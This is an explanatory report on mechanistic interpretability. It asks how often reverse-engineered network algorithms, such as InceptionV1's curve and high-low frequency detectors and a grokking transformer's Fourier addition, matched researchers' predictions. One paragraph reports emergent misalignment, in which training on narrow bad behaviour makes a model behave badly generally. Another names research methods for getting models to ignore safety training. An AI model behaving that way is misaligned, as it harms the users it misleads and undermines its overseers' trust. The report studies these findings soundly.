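# How often reverse-engineered neural network algorithms matched what researchers expected

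## What it means for a learned algorithm to have been expected

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying the numbers inside it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Since about 2020, researchers have fully or partly worked out the algorithms in networks that recognise images, do arithmetic, play board games and write text. In some cases somebody had predicted the algorithm, while in others nobody had mentioned it or the network did something different from what people had predicted.

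How often each of these happened affects how best to study a new network. If researchers can usually guess the algorithm in advance, they can write down candidates and test them. Otherwise, they will mostly reject their candidates or, worse, accept a wrong one, so they need to look inside the network first.

### How a network comes to hold an algorithm nobody wrote

A neural network consists of simple units, neurons, which sit in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function just replaces negative sums with zero:

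$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $y$ is the neuron's activation. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

Training starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are random too. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the real one, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more text. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but not the steps by which the network gets from input to answer. If a task needs intermediate steps, weights that carry out such steps produce less error than weights that don't,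 so over many adjustments the weights move towards values that carry them out.

A correct answer doesn't reveal the steps that produced it. A child who says that 8 + 7 is 15 may have counted up from 8, added 2 to make 10 and then 5 more, or remembered the answer. Training a neural network likewise rewards any method equally if it gives the right answer, so a researcher who predicts which method the network will learn could be wrong.

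### The parts of a transformer and the tools for studying them

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. Take one that reads "The capital city of France is" and continues with "Paris", an example that Rai and colleagues also use. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. In the notation of Rai and colleagues,

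$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. That running sum is the residual stream. The term $a$ comes from attention heads, the parts that move information between positions: a head working at the word "is" might give most of its weight to "France" and bring information about that word across. The term $f$ comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time, and it might turn "France, and the question is about capitals" into something that points to Paris. At the end the model converts the last vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. Whether a real model handles capitals by this neat route is a separate question; the example is here for the vocabulary.

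A feature is a property of the input, which might be "the country is France", that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the weights connecting them, that carries out one computation. An example is the head and the MLP layer that together produce "Paris".

Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Rai and colleagues define a feature as something a human can interpret. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer to define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not they match a human concept. The choice of definition affects what researchers can expect to find, because those who look only for things they can name will tend to find such things.

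One of three tools that recur in nearly all the studies is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. For example, they could run the model on prompts about a hundred countries, record the activations at the last word, and train a probe to tell European countries from the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a ladder of evidence where a probe establishes a correlation and a claim about what causes the output requires an intervention.

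Ablation is the less precise of the two interventions. The researcher removes a component, for instance by setting the output of one attention head to zero, and checks whether the model still outputs "Paris". The head may never normally produce zero, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to capitals. Many researchers therefore substitute the head's average output, which is better but may also be a value the head never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie around the edge of a circle, with their average at the centre, where no real input lands.

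Activation patching avoids much of this because the replacement value comes from another real input. The researcher runs the model on the France prompt and stores every activation, then does the same with "The capital city of Italy is", which yields "Rome". A third run repeats the France prompt with one component's activation copied from the Italy run. If "Paris" normally leads "Rome" by 6 logits but leads by only 3 after the swap (these numbers are invented), then that component carried much of the information about which country the prompt named. Copying from the Italy run into the France run shows which components the behaviour needs, and copying the other way shows which ones are enough to bring "Paris" back. Even a clean result may fit more than one algorithm.

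### How the scoring works

For each case there are two things to settle: whether anybody had an expectation, and how much of it came true.

An expectation counts as a recorded prediction if a source shows that somebody stated it before anyone knew the relevant result and that it was specific enough to turn out wrong. "The model will have learned something sensible about capitals" would not count, because it could hardly turn out wrong. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), a position paper, gives a more specific example for much the same task as the France prompt. From a conjecture about how models recall facts, it derives that some vectors in the first weight matrix of an MLP layer will respond strongly to the subject (here "France"), and that the corresponding vectors in the second matrix will promote words related to that subject.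 A researcher could look for such vectors and might find none. The paper also recommends making predictions about every component of a proposed mechanism and comparing it with rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations, but an expectation can count as a recorded prediction without meeting these further requirements.

This report lists expectations that researchers recalled afterwards alongside the score, but does not count them in it. In *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay about the inside of an image classifier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues write that they expected "something quite messy" when they began looking. There is no reason to doubt them, but nobody can check when they formed that expectation or how firm it was.

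Researchers often find something familiar that nobody had predicted. Olah and colleagues, for example, describe neurons that respond to curved lines as the kind of feature one might guess in advance. An algorithm or feature is a natural candidate if people already knew it from mathematics, neuroscience or earlier networks, but nobody is on record as predicting it for the network in question. In the remaining cases, nobody had any expectation.

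A prediction about a learned algorithm can be compared with the network at three levels of detail: representation (what the network encodes), procedure (the sequence of steps it goes through), and wiring (which components carry out which step). The prediction can succeed at one level and fail at the next.

Suppose researchers train a small transformer on bus journeys. The input lists the net change in passengers at each stop, and the output is the number on board at the end. Before examining the network's internals, one researcher predicts in writing that it will keep a running total, adding each stop's change to the previous total, with each layer handling one more stop. They then train a probe, which recovers the number of passengers on board at every stop from the activations. For changes of +5, +3, −2 and +4, the probe's outputs are 5, 8, 6 and 10.

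Next they patch the network at the third stop, overwriting the direction that holds the total so that the 6 becomes a 9 from another journey. A network that kept a running total would now finish with 13, but this one still finishes with 10. Although the direction did hold the total at stop three, nothing later depended on it. Further work shows that at each stop, a single attention head averages all the changes so far, and an MLP layer multiplies the average by the number of stops. For the last stop, that is 2.5 × 4 = 10.

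| Level | Prediction | Finding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | Number on board at every stop | Number on board at every stop | Held |
| Procedure | Add each change to the previous total | Average all changes so far, then multiply by the number of stops | Failed |
| Wiring | Each layer handles one more stop | One attention head and one MLP layer do the work | Failed |

A researcher who had stopped at the probe would have announced a success.

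The bus prediction is labelled partly matched because only some of it held. Matched means that a recorded prediction held at every level on which it made a claim. Contradicted means that there was a recorded prediction and the network did something else. Unanticipated means that no expectation is on record. This includes natural candidates, such as the curve detectors, with the candidate noted beside the label. Once a result is in, somebody can find a precedent for almost anything, so counting precedents as predictions would raise the match rate without anyone having predicted more. Readers who find this rule too strict can count the natural candidates as matches to get an upper figure as well as a lower one.

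The meaning of a label also depends on the level. A prediction only about representation can fail in one way, while the bus prediction could fail in three, so a prediction that claims more can score worse.

### Why a fair count is hard to get

Most algorithms look obvious once somebody has explained them. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and to blur on the other, but in retrospect found them simple and elegant. One small network's trigonometric solution to modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) also looked natural afterwards. Social scientists have worried about this for longer. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* reports a complaint by the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt that people typically judge the novelty of a finding after seeing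 the result, when hindsight has already biased them. The three economists launched a platform that collects forecasts before a study begins. Interpretability research seems to have nothing comparable.

Hindsight would matter less if authors wrote down their guesses beforehand, but they seldom do. An interpretability paper can present the algorithm before the evidence, regardless of which came first in the research. Presenting a finding as a prior hypothesis is called HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), and *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* stresses that researchers can do it unintentionally. The usual remedy is preregistration, a dated public statement of hypotheses and analysis plans. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* recommends it as a guard against both forgetting and hindsight, which seems right for projects in which a hypothesis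 may change every week.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, is one of a few recent interpretability papers to set expectations in advance. It fixed numerical thresholds before the analysis so that a claim that missed its threshold couldn't be quietly replaced with a weaker one that passed. It reports that three of its most useful results came from thresholds it failed to meet. Papers without thresholds have no comparable list of misses, so most of the researchers' wrong expectations have been lost.

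Expectations can also shape a result without ever being stated as a hypothesis. Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, describes how this happens with sparse autoencoders in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a satirical song about the field. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations up into a large set of candidate features, and its appeal is that nobody has to say beforehand what to look for. Potts says that in practice researchers have intuitions about what should come out, and when it doesn't, they adjust the set-up and run it again, which moves the result closer to what they expected. If Potts is right, some studies classed as open-ended because they start without a specific algorithm to test are less open than they look, and their agreement with intuition is weaker evidence that the intuition was correct.

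Researchers also tend to pick tasks that look soluble, and a task looks soluble partly because they can already imagine how a network might do it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for benchmarks built on real-world tasks that haven't been cherry-picked and where the true answer is known, which suggests the field lacks them. Projects that end in confusion rarely become papers. Both tendencies favour algorithms that people can recognise, so the published cases probably match expectations more often than networks in general do. Publication may also favour surprising algorithms, since they make better papers and a dull confirmation may go unpublished. It is unclear which effect is larger, but the bias towards recognisable algorithms seems more likely to dominate, because somebody still has to understand a surprising algorithm before it can be published.

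### Earlier counts and forecasting exercises

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often predictions about learned algorithms came true. The nearest things to it measure something else.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) checks whether each of ten well-known interpretability papers disclosed the assumptions behind its causal claims, but it doesn't count how many found the algorithm researchers expected. Some published forecasts of what the next interpretability paper would achieve also don't help here, because they predict how useful the paper will be rather than which algorithm it will find.

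*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) is closer in spirit. It studies model merging, in which engineers combine the weights of separately trained networks, and lists fourteen predictions that were frozen in advance, each with a stated confidence. Seven held, four failed and three split. The study kept the full text of every version of its plan, and these show that "in advance" can be ambiguous, because one set of hypotheses was written after the first main test but before any data existed for the experiments it concerned. That is legitimate, and it's visible only because the old versions survive. Fourteen predictions from one project can't establish how often predictions hold across a field.

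One way to test whether a result was expected is to ask people to predict it before they see it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who reported emergent misalignment (the finding that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general), told 80,000 Hours that his team did this in a small survey, and that the people they asked did not expect the result. The survey concerned a model's behaviour rather than its internal workings, but interpretability researchers could use the same method with very little effort.

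The best evidence on how well experts predict the results of AI research comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing and asked them which of two research ideas, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, would do better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each pair, and the majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Even choosing the best performer on each topic after the fact raised accuracy to only 60%. The test had just 45 pairs, so the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-30s to the low 60s. The pairs also came from published papers, so someone had already considered both ideas promising.

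It is hard to say what this result implies for guesses about algorithms. Those guesses aren't choices between two options, so there is no 50% baseline to compare them with. But a mathematician can sometimes work out that a task has only a few efficient solutions, which is a kind of reasoning that isn't available for predicting which of two training tricks will work better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that expertise in AI lets people predict how experiments will turn out.

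More recently, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five language models predict how each of 269 proposed changes would affect the score of a machine-learning system. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the outcomes, and all five models underestimated the large effects. Direction was easier to predict than size, and one would likewise expect a network's representation to be easier to predict than its procedure.

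None of these exercises required anyone to predict a network's algorithm before it was reverse-engineered, so the tally in the following sections is original to this report. It covers the best-known cases, which are not a random sample of networks or even of interpretability projects.

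## Neuron-by-neuron study of an image classifier

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI began to examine the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one at a time. The network sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories, which include about a hundred kinds of dog. This work became the Circuits project, which published most of its findings in 2020 and 2021. The researchers had no particular algorithm to test. They worked out what a neuron responded to and then asked how the network computed it.

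Researchers are unlikely to record predictions for an open-ended analysis like this. But these researchers often mentioned which findings had surprised them, which gives some idea of what they had expected.

### The catalogue of early neurons

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies each neuron at every position in the image with the same weights. The activation of a neuron at position $p$ is

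$$y(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_k \sum_d w_k(d)\, x_k(p+d)\Big)$$

where $x_k(p+d)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ in the layer before, at a distance and direction $d$ from $p$. The weights between any two neurons therefore form a small grid, often 5 by 5, and a researcher can look at that grid as a picture. A positive weight at the top left means that the later neuron becomes more active when the earlier one responds up and to the left of it.

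*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families. Most neurons in the first layer are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle, or detectors of colour contrast. The second layer has edge detectors that tolerate small shifts in position, much like the "complex cells" that neuroscientists had long known in animals. The third layer has detectors for lines, corners and tiny curves. The fourth, mixed3a, adds detectors for small circles and triangles, and the fifth, mixed3b, has detectors for object boundaries, partings in fur and very small heads.

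The authors suspected that some of these families were real groupings but called many others categories of convenience, and they had given some neurons only a few minutes' attention. Olah (2020) estimated in the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Some of the other neurons respond to unrelated things; one responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

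Researchers expected Gabor filters in the first layer. In their overview, Olah and colleagues write that they were "quite surprised" that families of neurons in later layers also recurred from one network to another. The way the network recognises dogs' heads was also a surprise. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, which inhibit each other over several layers before a final set of neurons combines them. They point out that the network could have used a cruder method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

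The cruder method would have fit a common view at the time, that image classifiers rely mainly on texture and local detail. The dog-head circuit is evidence against a strong version of that view. But the circuit doesn't count as a contradicted prediction, because the view is general and nobody seems to have used it to predict how InceptionV1 would handle dogs' heads.

### Curve detectors

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and together they cover most orientations.

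To check that these neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. This reliably produced a picture of a curve. The photographs that activated the neuron most also contained curves at the expected orientation. When the researchers rotated those photographs, the neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. The neurons also responded to drawings of artificial curves, but they responded little to straight lines and sharp corners.

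Neuroscientists had already found cells that respond to curves in the visual cortex of animals. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair had compared an image classifier with V4, an area of the visual cortex where many cells respond to the curvature of outlines, and reported similar tuning to shape. Olah and colleagues chose to study curves partly because researchers disagreed about which features networks detect. Nearly everyone accepted that networks have edge detectors, many doubted that they have detectors for ears or faces, and curves fell somewhere in between.

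The network builds its curve detectors in stages. Gabor filters feed detectors for lines and very small curves, which feed the early curve detectors in mixed3a, which feed the full detectors in mixed3b. In the last step, the positive weights between an early detector and a full detector of the same orientation lie along a curve in the 5-by-5 grid, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore responds to short pieces of curve at the right places along the arc, each pointing roughly the right way. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same places. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation.

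These grids are slightly simplified. In this part of InceptionV1, two layers connect through a narrow intermediate layer. The researchers multiplied the weights into and out of that layer together, which ignores a non-linear function between them.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their account of the curve-detecting circuit by building it themselves. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights of an empty network according to their understanding of the algorithm, without copying the trained weights. According to Olah, this took hundreds of neurons over five layers. The researchers then showed artificial curves of many radii and orientations to both networks and found that the hand-built neurons approximated the trained ones.

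The hand-built network is stronger evidence than a probe would give, because a wrong account of the steps would probably have produced a network that didn't detect curves. It doesn't prove that the account is complete, because it lacks the original's tolerance for colour and texture, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights in the original whose role they don't understand.

The set of curve detectors turned out to be incomplete too. No neuron in mixed3b responded well to curves at some orientations, and a few "double curve" neurons responded to two very different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined the network using sparse autoencoders, which can find features spread over several neurons. Some of the features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations, so the network did represent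 those curves even though no single neuron was dedicated to them.

Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve neurons, mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third feature resulted from a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty rose, the third feature weakened and the two curve detectors grew stronger.

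That test is reasonable, but it is close to the repeated adjusting of autoencoders that Potts warns about. This objection applies less to the new detectors that fill the gaps, because Gorton checked them against artificial curves of known orientation. Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples, so it doesn't establish how many features the neuron-by-neuron catalogue missed.

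### High-low frequency detectors

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a that respond where high spatial frequency (fine detail) meets low spatial frequency (almost no fine detail), each at its own range of orientations. The outline of a hummingbird photographed in focus against a blurred garden is one example of such a boundary. The researchers write that these detectors are not a feature they "would have expected a priori to find".

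The article next considers two ways the network could compute these detectors. A detector could combine earlier neurons that are already oriented, such as neurons that respond to a contrast of textures across a vertical line. Or it could combine unoriented neurons, some that respond to fine detail and some to smooth areas, and get its orientation only from where it places them.

The two routes imply different weights. If the detectors combine oriented parts, detectors for vertical and horizontal boundaries should use different earlier neurons, or rotated versions of the same kind. If the parts have no orientation, every detector can use the same neurons, and only their arrangement should change from one detector to the next.

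Schubert and colleagues looked at the strongest weights and found that the earlier neurons fell into two groups, which were the same for all the detectors. They then checked this with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of weights with a few simple patterns. For detector $n$, the approximation is

$$W^{(n)}_k(d) \approx h_k\, s^{(n)}_H(d) + l_k\, s^{(n)}_L(d)$$

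Here $h_k$ and $l_k$ are nonnegative and describe how strongly earlier neuron $k$ belongs to each group. The maps $s_H$ and $s_L$ describe where in the grid each group excites or inhibits the detector, so they can have either sign. Each detector has its own maps for the same two groups.

Nothing in the method requires the groups to relate to frequency. When the researchers tested them on artificial patterns, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, largely regardless of the pattern's angle. The two maps were close to opposites, with the low-frequency group inhibiting a detector where the high-frequency group excited it.

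A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a detector responds most strongly when detail is on the left. Its weights for the high-frequency group are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and those for the low-frequency group are the reverse.

| Image | High-frequency group | Low-frequency group | Sum | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail on the left, blur on the right | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
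| Detail on both sides | +1 − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur on both sides | 0 | −1 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur on the left, detail on the right | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The weights were therefore more consistent with a detector built without oriented parts. One earlier neuron, which already responds to a contrast of textures, seemed to be an exception. If the detector had used that neuron's orientation, the weights between the two should have formed a solid positive stripe down the middle of the grid. Instead, they followed the pattern for the high-frequency group.

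The two groups may have separated so clearly partly because the narrow intermediate step in InceptionV1 has a structure much like the factorisation itself. Schubert and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but report similar factors in networks without such a step.

The next layer, mixed3b, mostly uses the detectors to find the edges of objects. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. These neurons usually respond the same way whichever side has the detail, which makes sense if their role is only to detect that one object has ended and something else has begun.

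Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The detectors appear about 29% of the way through the layers of AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33% of the way through both Inception networks. The researchers also found likely examples in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. High-low frequency detectors were a surprise when first found, but researchers now have good reason to look for them about a third of the way through a new image classifier.

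### A similar feature in mice

In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested that artificial networks might predict features that biologists would later find in brains. They said some neuroscientists had proposed high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see), and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate twenty images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but should all excite it strongly. The next day they showed such images to the same mice. In 500 neurons, the images produced on average 75% of the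 response to the neuron's single best image, compared with a predicted 85%.

For many neurons, the twenty images shared a two-part structure, with a fixed pattern in one part of the neuron's field of view and almost any piece of a particular texture in the other. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred higher frequencies in the texture part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the opposite. Ding and colleagues cite the work on InceptionV1 and write that the property "closely parallels" that network's high-low frequency detectors.

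The parallel is loose, because both halves of a detector in InceptionV1 respond to a general range of frequencies, whereas the low-frequency half of a mouse neuron's field usually needs a specific pattern. The mouse study also doesn't show that the brain builds these neurons the same way. And it may not have been wholly independent, because one of its authors, Sophia Sanborn, had discussed links to neuroscience with the Circuits team before 2020. Still, the suggestion was published well before the result, which can't be said of either detector in InceptionV1.

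### Scoring the two detectors

Neither detector has a recorded prediction behind it, so both count as unanticipated at every level. They differ in whether a natural candidate existed.

| Level | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | Unanticipated; natural candidate from animal vision | Unanticipated; no natural candidate |
| Procedure | Unanticipated; natural candidate (join short edges into curves) | Unanticipated; two routes considered, neither predicted |
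| Wiring | Unanticipated; no natural candidate | Unanticipated; no natural candidate |

Two of these entries are debatable. Schubert and colleagues write that it is easy to imagine how a network could build curve detectors from edge detectors, but they wrote this after the team had seen how the network did it. The table lists the procedure as a natural candidate because neuroscientists had proposed since the 1960s that cells in the visual cortex combine the outputs of simpler cells, but this general principle doesn't specify the steps.

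The other is the high-low frequency detector. Ding and colleagues cite a 1986 psychology experiment on how people use differences in spatial frequency to separate an object from its background. The experiment studied what people perceive and didn't describe a neuron that responds to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, so it could be called a precedent only with hindsight.

On the more generous count, the curve detectors matched expectations at two levels and the high-low frequency detectors at none. These two cases don't give a rate for the whole network, because Olah and colleagues presented curves as an intuitive feature and high-low frequency detectors as a contrast to them. To estimate a rate, someone would have to ask vision scientists who hadn't seen the catalogue which features they expected in the first five layers, then compare their lists with the catalogue's feature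 families.

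## Open-ended analysis of a network that adds with Fourier components

Addition has an exact formula to compare a network's output with, which the Circuits team lacked when they studied how InceptionV1 recognises dogs. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, and understood it well enough to replace its output with a short trigonometric expression. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) gave the first account of the algorithm, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a more thorough one.

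On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 makes 130, which is 17 more than a full turn, so the answer is 17.

### Grokking

The project grew out of a puzzle about training. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues had trained small transformers on some of the entries in tables of arithmetic operations and tested them on the rest. The networks soon memorised the training entries but did badly on the others. If training went on for long enough, however, accuracy on the unseen entries rose steeply to nearly 100%, without any new data. The researchers called this grokking. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), they found it because a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

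Power and colleagues also plotted the vectors that a network had learned for the numbers in modular addition. The vectors formed a circle, with numbers that differ by 8 next to each other. Nanda and Lieberum mention that *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) reported a circle too. So researchers had seen a circle before anyone knew how a network could use it to add.

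Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had no idea what was going on, but thought the model was so tiny that he should be able to reverse-engineer it. Lieberum found that a single layer was enough for grokking, which made the job easier. Their network has four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. It reads three tokens, the numbers $x$ and $y$ and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each possible answer $z$ from 0 to 112. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The network soon got all the training pairs right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it got nearly all the others right too.

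Each number enters the network as a one-hot list of 113 entries. For the number 60, the entry at position 60 is 1 and all the others are 0. Nothing in that list indicates that 60 is close to 61 or larger than 5, so the network can't simply add two quantities and subtract 113 when the total is 113 or more. It first has to learn a way to represent the numbers.

Lieberum noticed that many of the activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that this pattern led them to try a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. When they applied it to the table that turns each number into a vector, only six of 56 possible frequencies contributed substantially. This doesn't happen in a network with random weights. Nanda still had to study the weights for about a week and a half to see what the waves were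 for.

### How the network adds

Suppose each number $x$ is a point on a circle at an angle of $2\pi x/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn returns to the start, the sum wraps around at 113 without an extra step.

The circle doesn't have to list the numbers in their usual order. Each step from one number to the next can move $k$ places instead of one, which gives the angle

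$$w_k x, \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where $k$ is the frequency. At frequency 14, going up by 8 moves 112 places, one short of a full turn, so numbers that differ by 8 become neighbours, as they were on the circle that Power and colleagues plotted. Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ give mirror images of the same circle, which leaves 56 different ones.

The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on the circle. This takes only a table with 113 entries, because the network has to handle only 113 angles.

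Next, the attention heads and the MLP layer multiply the coordinates for $x$ by the coordinates for $y$. Two identities from school trigonometry turn these products into the coordinates of the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(x+y)) = \cos(w_k x)\cos(w_k y) - \sin(w_k x)\sin(w_k y)$$

$$\sin(w_k(x+y)) = \sin(w_k x)\cos(w_k y) + \cos(w_k x)\sin(w_k y)$$

The network then has to turn a point on a circle into 113 logits. It does this by comparing the point with the position of every possible answer $z$:

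$$\cos(w_k(x+y-z)) = \cos(w_k(x+y))\cos(w_k z) + \sin(w_k(x+y))\sin(w_k z)$$

The left-hand side is 1 if $z$ is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and it is smaller for every other $z$. The values $\cos(w_k z)$ and $\sin(w_k z)$ don't depend on the input, so they can be fixed weights. Finally, the network adds up the results for its few frequencies, giving each a weight $\alpha_k$:

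$$\text{logit}(z) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(x+y-z))$$

Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication. Later papers usually call it the Clock algorithm.

### An example modulo 7

A smaller clock makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take $x = 5$ and $y = 4$ modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1 each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give

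$$\cos(w(x+y)) = (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

$$\sin(w(x+y)) = (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

and these are the coordinates of 2. Comparing this point with each of the seven possible answers gives the scores in the second column below. The other columns repeat the calculation at frequencies 2 and 3, the only others available modulo 7.

| Answer $z$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
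| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

At frequency 1 alone, the correct answer has the highest score, but the answers 1 and 3 come fairly close, with 0.62 each. The next-highest answers are 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and 0 and 4 at frequency 3. Only the correct answer scores well at all three frequencies, so its scores add up to 3, while those of every other answer add up to −0.5.

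With 113 numbers, a single frequency would leave a much narrower lead. The best wrong answers would score 0.998, and to put the correct answer 10 logits ahead of them, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500. That takes large weights, which weight decay discourages. Adding a second frequency can widen the lead with smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues point out that an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If the network's five frequencies had equal weights, the correct answer would total 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

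### The evidence for the formula

The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sixth frequency in the embedding table, 31, seems to have no use later in the network, and Nanda and Lieberum didn't know why it was there.

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the weights that connect the MLP neurons to the logits. If the account is right, these weights should contain $\cos(w_k z)$ and $\sin(w_k z)$ for the five frequencies and little else. These ten waves reproduced the weights with an error below 0.55% of their overall size. Each wave corresponds to a direction in the neurons' activations, along which the activations should follow $\cos(w_k(x+y))$ or $\sin(w_k(x+y))$. Those functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

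They then fitted the formula for the logits to the network's actual logits. The formula has five adjustable numbers, the weights $\alpha_k$, and it accounted for 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. Overfitting can hardly explain such a close fit with so few adjustable numbers.

A formula can fit well and still miss something the network depends on, so the researchers also changed the network and measured its loss. The loss is the average of $-\ln(\text{probability of the correct answer})$. A loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ means the network gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in four million. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

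| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the logits with the formula | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten wave directions in the MLP layer | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the others did no harm.

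The improvements are tiny in practice because the network was already almost perfect, but they rule out one way the account could have been wrong. The network could have relied on a second method for some pairs, contained in the 5% of the variance that the formula leaves out. If so, replacing the logits with the formula should have increased the loss, but the loss fell by about four-fifths.

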